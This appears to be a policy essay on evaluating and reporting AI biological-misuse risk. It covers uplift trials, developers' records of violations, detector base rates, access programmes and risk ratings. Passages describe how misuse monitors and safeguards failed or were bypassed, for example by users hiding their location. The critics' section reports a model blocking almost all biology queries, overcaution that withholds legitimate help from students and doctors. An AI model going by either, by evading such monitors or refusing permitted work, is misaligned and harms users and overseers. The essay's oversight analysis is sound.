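| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

On the original count, 21% of the people who reached the hands-on stage with the right materials succeeded. On the recount, 41% of those with a workable plan did. More than half of the 60 had gone wrong before their manual skill could matter, and in the transcripts the models often gave them incorrect advice.

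The 41% may overstate the average novice's ability. The 29 people who ended up with a workable plan were perhaps more careful or able than the rest, and might also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others could have failed at the hands-on stage even with the right plan.

They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did, which removes one reason to assume that the 2025 result still holds. If all 60 people had had a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be a third of the AI group instead of about a sixth, although this is an optimistic guess for a single task.

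None of this measures how novices perform with current models. Better advice helps only if people ask for it, believe it and can carry it out, and testing that would require a new trial. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a completed wet-lab trial of 2026 models. Reflection said in November that its own wet-lab trials, for more capable models, were at an early stage.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

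Some of the disagreement comes from using the term "tacit knowledge" for very different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio distinguished expert judgement that someone could in principle write down, physical skill that is hard to put into words, and knowledge that a team holds collectively. They also ranked skills by how long they take to learn, and estimated that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques within weeks but needs years of experience to diagnose a failure nobody has documented.

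Jia and colleagues conclude that inexperience with basic laboratory work is a weak protection against misuse, because thousands of school and university students learn such skills every year. But they accept that the need for expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices.

The 2025 trial gives their argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. But about 94% of all participants did not complete the core sequence, even with eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The recount suggests that some of those failures came from bad planning, so the trial does not show how many were due to a lack of manual skill.

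A model report should name the skill it means, because a claim like "tacit knowledge remains a barrier" is nearly impossible to check. A developer could instead report that most novices learned one basic technique without AI, that few completed a longer sequence, and that the developer does not know how much the novices would have benefited from better advice.

### Harmless stand-ins

Wet-lab trials use safe substitutes because it would be irresponsible to ask novices to make something dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a substitute may not perfectly imitate the real task. Researchers also have to choose whether to follow a whole process or study one step closely, and whether to let participants use any method or supply equipment for only one.

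The 2025 trial was easier than a real attempt in several ways. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial did not test whether they could obtain either. The researchers separated the tasks and simplified some of them, and nobody had to combine the results. A novice who completed all five tasks would still not have shown that they could carry out a complete project.

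Other features made the trial harder. Participants could not ask another person for help, study at home or work outside the four-hour sessions. The trial lasted eight weeks, and a determined person might spend far longer. Nobody knows whether these restrictions outweigh the help participants received.

The stand-in may also affect the two groups differently. If AI is especially good at helping people find suppliers or organise a project, a trial that provides everything will miss that uplift. If the AI's advice is weaker on unfamiliar organisms than on common harmless ones, the trial will exaggerate the uplift. The report should therefore explain what the stand-in leaves out and, where the developer can tell, whether the omission probably makes the measured uplift too high or too low.

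### Models age faster than trials

Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. The AI group received two of the newer models partway through, one of them only four days before the end, so it did not have the same tools throughout.

A company with a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it does not have time for a trial of this kind. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check whether the quicker written tests are a good guide. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. According to the post, skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money, because a trial costs about as much as developing a major biology benchmark and adding another model to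 an existing trial is cheap.

This arrangement assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial has worrying results. The developer of a model with downloadable weights cannot do this, so it has a much stronger reason to wait for the trial.

When a developer cites an old trial in a new report, it should give the dates of the models and explain why the result still applies. The internet group's success rate goes out of date more slowly than the AI group's, and it remains useful as a non-AI baseline if the next trial uses similar people and tasks.

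### The people nobody has tested at the bench

Nearly all the laboratory evidence concerns novices, the group named in several companies' thresholds. But experienced people are closer to being able to cause harm, and they may get more out of a model because they can tell when it is wrong. OpenAI's 2024 trial found weak evidence that experienced people benefit more.

Anthropic has since found a clearer effect on written plans. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with access to the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. No wet-lab trial with experienced biologists appears to have been published.

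Such trials are difficult to run. The METR post notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. Research that explores new dual-use methods also needs stricter oversight. Surveys of working scientists are easier to run. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This evidence is indirect at best, because the scientists were doing ordinary work and were not compared with a group that had no AI.

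A well-equipped group with good scientists may show little relative uplift because it can already do so much. Chan and colleagues argue that a small improvement could still matter more for such a group, because the group has the staff and equipment to use it. They recommend reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

### The ethics of running and publishing a trial

A wet-lab trial exposes beginners to ordinary laboratory hazards and may teach some of them skills with harmful uses. For the 2025 trial, an independent ethics board approved the plan, participants gave written consent, and everyone completed safety training. The researchers paid participants by the hour, so anyone who withdrew was still paid for the time they had spent. The tasks used harmless materials and were unconnected, so completing them could not produce a dangerous organism.

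An advisory board of specialists considered the risks of publication before authorising it. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies whose models were tested, helped fund the work and had a representative on that board. The paper discloses this and states that the funders had no authority over the study's design. Readers need that information because a company could have an interest in whether an alarming result is published.

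Planning trials are physically safe, but a participant who succeeds produces a hazardous document. A developer should say who can read the plans and what will happen to them after grading, in enough detail to show that it has thought about how to handle them.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the risk that publishing their results would draw attention to what AI can do for people with little training. They published overall scores because hiding the evidence would make it harder for governments and companies to prepare, but they left out operational detail.

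## Recording and reporting violations of usage policy

Trials with volunteers estimate what a model could add to a person's abilities, but they can't show whether anyone outside a study wants that help. The best evidence on this is the record of what people ask a model to do, which only the developer has.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives the fullest public account of such records. It includes the five suspected cases of biological misuse, in which the users were working scientists. Anthropic believed that no private company in any industry had previously published such evidence of possible biological misuse.

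### From a blocked request to a confirmed project

Suppose a developer forbids using its model to forge antiques. Making new oak look old is a dual-use skill, because restorers also need it when they replace a broken table leg.

A blocked request shows only that a filter stopped an answer. The user may well be a furniture restorer. A policy violation means that the user broke a particular rule, which may have nothing to do with forgery, such as a rule against opening an account under a false name. To report a suspected harmful project, the developer needs several pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion. A user might ask how to age a new table, then how to copy a dead craftsman's mark, then for help inventing the table's previous owners. That looks like forgery, but the user could be writing a crime novel. The developer can call the project confirmed only when evidence from outside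 the conversations proves it, such as the table appearing at an auction with its invented history.

A developer should count these events separately. A total that adds a thousand blocked requests to one confirmed project tells readers almost nothing.

Anthropic's five cases are at most suspected projects, and the company does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It is much more certain that they broke its rules, because they concealed their identities or locations to use models that it does not offer in their regions.

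### What to write down

A useful record has eight items. The example continues the case of the possible forger.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule broken | The ban on forging antiques |
| How the developer found the case | A filter flagged the question about the craftsman's mark, and an analyst then read a month of conversations |
| Model used | The small free model, with web search |
| Help given | General advice on ageing oak and two drafts of an ownership history, but no drawing of the mark |
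| Estimated uplift | A few hours saved on the oak, compared with a search engine; a more convincing history than the user's own draft |
| Action taken | Closed the account on 3 May; the user came back on 9 May and lost a second account |
| Who received a warning | An association of auction houses, but not the police |
| Confidence | Moderate, because the requests would also fit a novel |

The developer can look up most of these items, but uplift and confidence are judgements. The developer cannot measure uplift as it could in a trial, because nobody has watched the same user attempt the same work without the model. It can still say what it is comparing the model with, such as a search engine, a helpful colleague or a rival's chatbot.

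Anthropic's five accounts are uneven by this standard. The company says how it found the first case, in which a classifier blocked a request, but not what led it to the others. It names the models in the second and third cases. It says it shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and other affected AI companies. For the rest, it gives only a general statement that it shares intelligence "where appropriate". It doesn't give a confidence rating for any of the cases.

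### How Anthropic graded the help

Three of the cases concern viruses, and two concern toxins and venoms.

| Case | Subject | What the safeguards did | Help that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the properties of a virus | Blocked a grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| 2 | How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Literature, planning, data analysis and editing |
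| 3 | How a family of viruses evades immune defences | Did not block the work | A complete grant application |
| 4 | Venom molecules, with medicines as the stated aim | Blocked little of the work | A collection of molecules and software to optimise them |
| 5 | Redesigned toxins, mostly with medicines as the stated aim | Blocked little of the work | Computer-based redesign and progress reports |

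Anthropic explicitly estimates uplift only for the second case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. After examining the exchanges, Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and "primarily clerical". It added that this fits what it knows of the two models, which cannot do expert-level biology.

Anthropic's use of the word "clerical" is strange, since it covers data analysis and study design, which most scientists would consider central to their work. Anthropic may mean that the model's contributions were routine. A scale with defined steps would be clearer. From lowest to highest, the steps might be editing, finding papers, analysing data, choosing the next experiment, and solving a problem that the researcher had been unable to solve. A developer could then report the highest step that the model reached and the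 step that took up most of the conversations.

In the third case, Opus 5 drafted the grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans, which is much more than clerical help. But the applicant described having access to a specialised laboratory and could probably have written the application without AI. If so, the model saved time without giving the applicant a new ability. Anthropic does not say how much time it saved, or whether the plan was better than one the applicant would have written alone.

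In the same document's section on hacking, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, and looks for changes in speed, scale and depth. This definition works for a theft with a known number of victims. But Anthropic reports no harm in any of the five biological cases, so the uplift in those cases would be zero, however good the scientific advice was. Records of biological misuse therefore need a measure of the help the AI gave.

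The safeguards let through most of the work on toxins and venoms, which Anthropic says was by design. Its classifier is meant to keep novices from getting information about known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these users were skilled researchers working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot separate the two uses when the user's intent is unclear.

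A record of a violation should distinguish between refusing a request and stopping a user later, because only a refusal prevents the help. News coverage blurred this distinction. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO, reported the company's statement that it had blocked each of the malicious activities it identified. In the five biology cases, the safeguards clearly blocked requests in the first and restricted the second, but the scientists in the other three received substantial help before Anthropic closed their accounts.

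### What the bans rested on

In both toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the users for breaking its rules on location. It did not find that either researcher had misused biology.

A location rule is convenient for a developer because a user's location is much easier to prove than their intent. The developer can act quickly without accusing a working scientist of building a weapon. But if it reported "five accounts banned after biological investigations", most readers would assume that it had found five cases of biological misuse, even if the accounts were banned for their location. The developer should state the ground for each ban and, if there were two, which would have been enough alone.

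Location rules also treat similar research differently, since a scientist in a permitted country could do the same work on toxins without breaking the rules. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes an anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity who thinks the cases are consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same help that their American and European counterparts already get.

A ban may not last, either. Anthropic closed the accounts in the first case in May, and the operator was back within days. One group can therefore account for many bans, so a rising total may reflect the same people returning.

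### What specialists made of the cases

Two former US officials who read Anthropic's findings before publication were alarmed. Andrew Weber, who once oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, told the New York Times that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called them real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking such help. Both went further than Anthropic did. The same story, Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying that it does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

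Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that these pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute is not proof of a weapons programme either, since the US military funds research on infectious diseases to protect its own troops. He would want to see the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. He accepted that concealment can be a sign of such a programme, but said it could also come from scientists' desire for the best tools.

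Anthropic's partial answer is that researchers in a weapons programme may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An innocent explanation from a sincere scientist is therefore not conclusive.

That history is a good reason to look beyond what users say about their work. But on its own it would make any research suspicious, because an innocent appearance would count as evidence of a hidden purpose. Koblentz's list is more useful because each item could strengthen or weaken the suspicion. Anthropic published one such item, the link to a military institute in the first case, along with some information about state funding. It withheld the names and countries that outsiders would need to check the rest. On the published evidence, Koblentz's reading is easier to defend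 than Weber's.

Another objection is that a company should not make these decisions alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases but regretted that both were voluntary. When reporting is voluntary, a company can choose which cases to publish.

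### How the cases came to light

Anthropic says that its case studies are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. Five such cases can show that a kind of violation happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

Anthropic's search method also affected which cases it found. The company had reason to look closely at users who hid their location, so its cases came from regions where it does not sell Claude. Readers can learn little from these cases about misuse in countries where Claude is available.

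Anthropic also has a commercial interest in arguing that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities, because it runs one. The argument may still be right, and the two toxin cases support it fairly well. But readers should know how the company chose its examples, and a developer could reassure them by publishing a few cases picked at random from its files alongside the most dramatic ones.

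In a broader search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential.

"Most" implies that no more than about 17 of the 35 raised concern, but the true number could be three or 15, and Gounder points out that Anthropic did not give it. Other coverage lost the distinction. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reported for CNN that all 35 or so efforts involved "potentially concerning activity". Anthropic could probably have prevented that mistake by publishing the number.

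Headlines can also overstate carefully worded findings. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presents the weapons research as fact in its headline, while the article quotes the company's statement that it does not assert harmful intent. A developer can't control headlines, but it can state the status of its cases in the first sentence of its summary, for example, "We found five suspected projects and confirmed none."

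### Why counts need denominators

Suppose a model has one million conversations in a month, and ten of them violate its rules on biology. A detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations.

Real violations flagged = 0.90 × 10 = 9

Harmless conversations flagged = 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

Share of flags that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

A company could truthfully announce that its systems had flagged 1,009 conversations for possible biological misuse, even if 1,000 of them were harmless. This can happen with a quite accurate detector because of what statisticians call the base-rate problem. Real violations are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

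Human review reduces false alarms, but they can still outnumber the real violations. If reviewers uphold all nine real violations and mistakenly uphold 1% of the false alarms, 19 cases remain, and ten of them are innocent.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to trends. If engineers halve the detector's false-alarm rate, flags will fall from 1,009 to about 509 without any change in users' behaviour, and a reader might conclude that misuse had halved. If the model becomes twice as popular and nothing else changes, flags will rise to about 2,018, which might suggest that misuse had doubled. To prevent such mistakes, the developer should publish how many conversations it screened, how many it flagged and how many reviewers upheld, along with any changes to the detector.

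The tenth violation, which the detector missed, is the hardest to report. The developer could have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. But if they read 1,000 and found no violations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed violations would be about 0.3%, using the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the sample size. That would allow for up to 3,000 missed violations in a million conversations, so the sample would be far too small to rule out a single missed violation.

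A practical way to test a violation detector is to have testers stage violations and count how many it catches. A claimed detection rate of 90% should come with the number of staged attempts and a warning that real offenders may behave differently from testers.

The number of violations a developer reports also depends on the unit it counts. In Anthropic's second case, one researcher sent and received thousands of messages. In the third, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared a single account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The third case adds tens of thousands to the total if the developer counts messages, one if it counts accounts, and more than a dozen if it counts people. Research projects are probably the most meaningful unit for biology, because one project can spread over many conversations that look harmless separately. They are also the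 hardest to count, since an analyst has to decide which conversations belong together.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), monitors block answers that look unsafe, which triggers an automated review and, where necessary, a human one. The company can suspend accounts, investigate users further and, in "egregious cases", notify the police. It gives no figures for any of these steps. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, called this approach a commendable step forward but said that the real test would be how the protections perform. Publishing enforcement figures would be an obvious way to show that.

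In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. The story, summarised by Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, relied partly on current and former employees of AI companies. Specialists who later reviewed the exchanges reportedly judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI had banned the users without informing the authorities.

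"Hundreds" is hard to interpret. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, so the number about biological weapons was smaller, perhaps much smaller. The figure also comes without a total number of users. If it meant 500 people out of 500 million, that would be one user in a million. Even then, 500 people would have made such requests, and the accuracy of some answers is troubling however rare the requests were. The figure also doesn't show whether such requests are becoming more common, or what share of them the safeguards stopped.

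The same episode shows why a developer needs to keep reporting after a model's release. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Journal, says that employees kept finding problematic answers from GPT-5 after its release, but OpenAI still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. The model report could not have included those answers because people had not yet asked the questions. A regular update could have described what the employees found and explained why the company still thought a lower rating was right.

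Without the company's records, public databases of AI incidents can do little more than repeat what journalists have found. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, added the ChatGPT story to its monitor of AI incidents in July. The entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), labels its summary as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

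OpenAI has a regular outlet for this information, a series of threat reports that it has published for two years and that includes *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026). Like Anthropic's reports, these consist of case studies, which are better for explaining misuse than for measuring it. Google also publishes on threats to its models, and earlier in 2026 it described attempts to copy their abilities. As of early December, it does not appear to have published an account of biological cases. None of the three companies seems to issue regular figures on biological flags, upheld violations, bans and referrals.

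### Records of approved access

Kolt and colleagues want records of approved access as well as violations. They also propose that developers collect identity information from people who seek the most sensitive capabilities. Under the "principle of least privilege", developers would give each person only the access their work requires.

These records are becoming more important as companies require users to apply for access to advanced biology capabilities. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) noted in August that Anthropic does not offer protein design and other research biology for general use in its most capable model. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises access for institutions with a suitable mission, expertise, governance and safeguards. Approved users can get more help than anyone else, so approving the wrong person could do more damage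 than failing to flag a conversation on the public service.

For each approval, the developer should record who applied, what work they described, who made the decision, which restrictions the approval lifted and when it expires. It should also list the individuals who may log in, because an institution's good reputation offers little protection if it shares its account with unapproved people. The names can stay confidential, and the public version could be a few sentences of figures, such as: "Of 400 organisations that applied, we approved 310. We later withdrew access from 12 of those (about 4%), nine for letting unapproved people log in and three because their work did not match their application."

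Figures on refusals are useful too. If a company turned down nearly every applicant from small universities, its programme might be safe but would hold back a lot of legitimate science.

Approved access also makes the remaining flags easier to interpret. Suppose professional biologists triggered half of the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example, and all of these biologists moved to a separate service for approved users. The public service would then have about 509 flags instead of 1,009, and the share of flags that were real violations would nearly double to 1.8%. That is still low, but reviewers would have about half as much to read. The benefit is smaller if scientists in some countries cannot apply, because their ordinary work will continue to look like evasion.

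### Keeping and reading conversations

Developers can only investigate conversations that they have kept. A filter can screen a single request without storing it, but the pattern in Anthropic's second case appeared over weeks of messages. Anthropic therefore argues that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention, along with checks on users and their institutions.

Many scientists have good reasons to object to scrutiny of their conversations, which may contain unpublished ideas, patients' details or a company's secrets. In Anthropic's 30-day search, most of the research that analysts identified was ordinary science, so most of the researchers drew scrutiny only because of the institutions they worked at or with.

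Anthropic also sees such records as a source of intelligence. It writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" of value to defenders, and that developers can see things that governments cannot. This benefits the public if it gives early warning of a weapons programme. But a scientist with an unpublished discovery would worry about the company learning of it this way, particularly if staff could pass the information to a foreign government.

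A developer can reduce the conflict by publishing its rules. It should state how long it keeps ordinary and flagged conversations, what has to happen before a person reads them, who can read them, and when it deletes the records of users it has cleared. It could also publish how many users' conversations its staff read and how many of those users it cleared. These figures would give outsiders some idea of how much privacy users lose, without helping attackers.

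Developers should protect users' names more strictly than their conversations. Anthropic withheld the scientists' identities and countries, along with the agents and techniques, because exposure could endanger people who may have done nothing wrong. This was right for suspected projects, although it prevents other scientists from challenging the company's interpretation. The users can't easily defend themselves either, so a developer should say whether a banned scientist can appeal and how many appeals have succeeded.

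### When to tell the authorities

The legal deadlines for incident reports rarely apply to suspected misuse, so developers mostly decide for themselves when to contact the authorities. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it refers requests to the police when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. It referred none of the hundreds of users in the Journal's story under that standard.

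Not reporting the conversation could have been reasonable. Many people ask about poisons out of curiosity or for a story, and a company that referred every flag in the earlier example would send the police about 1,000 innocent people for every nine offenders. The police would soon stop paying attention, and students might become afraid to ask about toxicology. But the company is judging danger from text alone. The police may know that the same person has made threats or bought unusual materials, and they cannot connect those facts to the conversation if they never hear about it.

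As a middle course, a company could set its standard for referral in advance, with advice from the police and public-health specialists, and have someone outside the enforcement team review a sample of the cases it did not refer. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe their procedures for investigating violations and their plans for responding to deliberate misuse. An outside reader could then judge whether the company had followed its own procedures.

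The police are not always the right people to receive a report of a violation. In Anthropic's first case, the users were abroad and their research may have been legal where they worked, so local police could have done little. Anthropic informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies, which could check their own systems. If a laboratory seemed to be handling a virus unsafely, a health agency might be more useful to tell.

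A public report can give the number of referrals by type of recipient, the developer's standard for making a referral and the typical delay between discovery and referral. If a developer reported 40 suspected projects and no referrals, readers could ask whether its suspicions were weak or its standard was too high.

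## Stating a risk level and having it checked

A model report usually reduces its biological evidence to a few words, such as "High capability" or "very low risk". The evidence is often mixed. The same model may beat specialists on a written test, make little measurable difference to novices' laboratory work, and refuse most dangerous requests. A developer has to decide what each result can prove before stating a level.

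### Has it, lacks it, or cannot rule it out

A developer can claim that its model has a dangerous capability (a "rule-in" claim) or that the model lacks it (a "rule-out" claim). It can also say that it cannot rule the capability out, which means the evidence does not settle whether the model has it.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps beginners tune a piano. It decides beforehand that the help would matter if the success rate were at least 15 percentage points higher with the model than with a search engine alone. Here are three possible results.

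| Measured gain | 95% confidence interval | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 26 points | 18 to 34 | The model gives beginners this much help |
| 4 points | −4 to 12 | The model does not, at least for people like these on this task |
| 4 points | −8 to 16 | The developer cannot rule it out |

The two trials with a gain of 4 points differ only in precision, which would be explained by one having a little over twice as many participants as the other. A developer could truthfully describe both as finding "no significant uplift", but only the larger trial rules out a gain of 15 points.

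The kind of study matters as much as its size. In August 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, set out plans for a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The plan, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, separates three kinds of study by what each can establish.

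Capability tests estimate what a model or a configured system can do. A low score helps rule out a capability only if the test could detect it and the testers brought out the model's best performance.

Safeguard tests show whether particular controls limit harmful help in the configuration tested, but they are not evidence that the underlying model lacks the capability. For example, a developer's report that "the model refused 98% of dangerous requests" gives useful information about the filters but doesn't show what would happen without them.

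Uplift studies estimate how access to AI changes what people achieve, but only for the people, tasks and tools in the study.

NTI adds that "none of these evaluations directly measure biological risk". To assess risk from an evaluation result, a developer also has to connect the capability to a particular attacker and the obstacle it would help that attacker overcome.

An uplift study that shows a clear gain over a named baseline is therefore the strongest support for a rule-in claim about people. A high test score supports only the narrower claim that the model can do the tested tasks. A rule-out claim needs either a low score on a sensitive, well-run test with safeguards off, or a large trial whose whole interval lies below the risk threshold. "We cannot rule it out" requires the least evidence, so it is the easiest claim to make carelessly. A developer that makes it should name the tests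 that could have ruled out the risk and report the model's results on them.

The working group also plans to give its members the same finding and ask what each would do about safeguards or release. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or applied different decision rules. That would help explain why two companies give similar models different risk levels. But the group will not evaluate individual models or certify anyone's results. It will discuss only public information, and it does not publish its list of members.

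### Anthropic's ratings for known weapons

Anthropic explained its reasoning in its February 2026 risk report. For known chemical and biological weapons, it compared the strongest model under its stricter safeguards with Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model under its lighter safeguards.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4 or 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 or a similar model | Line for stricter safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
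| Two-day planning trial (internet-only group scored 25%) | 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times | 42% ± 11%, or 1.70 times | 2.8 times |
| A long virology task for an AI agent | 0.912 | 0.635 | 0.8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 48.3% | 39.7% | None; every model beats the experts' 22.1% |
| Four tests of laboratory-related skill | Above people on all four | Below people on all four | None given |

A score 2.8 times that of the internet-only group would be 70%. The range for Opus 4, 50% to 76%, includes 70%, while the range for Sonnet 4, 31% to 53%, is well below it. If these ranges are ordinary margins of error and the internet-only score is reliable, the trial could rule out the worrying level of help for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

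Anthropic drew the same distinction when it released both models in May 2025. It was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for stricter safeguards on Opus 4, but was comfortable doing so for Sonnet 4. Anthropic has since described the step as "a precautionary decision". The evidence was mixed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but also made critical errors that would stop many people from succeeding.

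Some of the February figures came from older models. The planning trial and the Deloitte exercise used Opus 4, which was nine months old by then, and Anthropic did not repeat them for Opus 4.6, though it labelled the substitutions clearly. The substitutions only slightly weaken a claim that Anthropic cannot rule out the capability, because a newer and generally stronger model is unlikely to be less helpful, but they would badly weaken a claim that it can.

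Anthropic now applies the stricter safeguards to any model at least as generally capable as Opus 4, and reserves the expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for the lighter safeguards. It admits to "significant uncertainty" about the actual risk, because it does not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

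### A safeguard failure changes the rating

Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating describes the models together with their safeguards, so it can be low even if the capability is high. The low rating also depends on the safeguards running everywhere.

Anthropic's blocking filters had been off on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, and the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. No new test had shown that the models were more capable.

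Along with the correction, Anthropic reported the results of a search for misuse. A model searched the human side of about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that it made other unknown gaps more likely. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gives the August ratings as low for both known and novel weapons.

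Few companies publish corrections of their own risk ratings, and this correction makes the later rating more credible. It also illustrates the working group's warning about safeguard tests, because evidence that a filter works on the public service is not evidence that it works on a different platform.

### Novel weapons and a moving threshold

It has become harder to judge whether models can help produce novel weapons. In February, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce such weapons, and rated the risk as low "with substantial uncertainty". In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again judged that the model fell below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

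Those two statements are compatible only because the threshold had changed. The Next Web points out that it once covered AI that could "significantly help" such groups. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it hard to say that Mythos 5 was below the threshold.

Companies may have good reasons for the narrower wording, since "significant" help is vague and a capable model might give a well-equipped laboratory significant help with almost anything. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts replacing an expert as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also expects that if any leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way around it. Companies could answer that suspicion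 by assessing a new model against both the old and the new wording for at least one report after a change.

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI had taken the same precaution a month before GPT-5, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, also without "definitive evidence". A year later, it was still "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High. The word "treating" matters because a company can treat a model as dangerous without claiming that it is.

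The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) shows why the company had trouble either confirming or ruling out the High level. Astra's raw scores passed the expert threshold on two of the four written tests for that level. Those scores were too high to rule out useful help for novices, but none of the four tests involved a novice, so the High rating was again a precaution. Astra's lower scores on the harder tests gave OpenAI some basis for ruling out the Critical level, although the thresholds for those tests were preliminary.

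OpenAI has reached firmer conclusions about hacking than about biology. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. By 3 September, it was stating that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold". Its biology rating, however, had stayed precautionary for more than a year. This is probably because testers can let a model attack a practice network from beginning to end, whereas no responsible tester would let a novice attempt the real biological task.

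A reader could easily miss the biology rating, because none of the seven main points in OpenAI's public safety overview for Astra gives a level for biology. OpenAI also updated the full card twice in the month of release, so anyone quoting it should note the version's date.

### Can a precaution be wrong?

Critics can object that "we cannot rule it out" is impossible to disprove. If no attack happens, the developer can credit its safeguards, and if a trial finds no uplift, it can call the trial too small. Meanwhile, the safeguards restrict legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5, which let it offer the model for other work but kept students and doctors from getting help with most biology questions.

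Defenders reply that false reassurance does more harm than a false alarm. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that flawed assessments, including those that put too much weight on tacit knowledge, may create "a false sense of security" and so make an attack more likely.

Simple arithmetic supports the reply up to a point. Let *p* be the probability that the model really has the capability, *L* the expected loss if it does and has no safeguards, *r* the share of that loss which the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost to legitimate users. The safeguards are worthwhile if:

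*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

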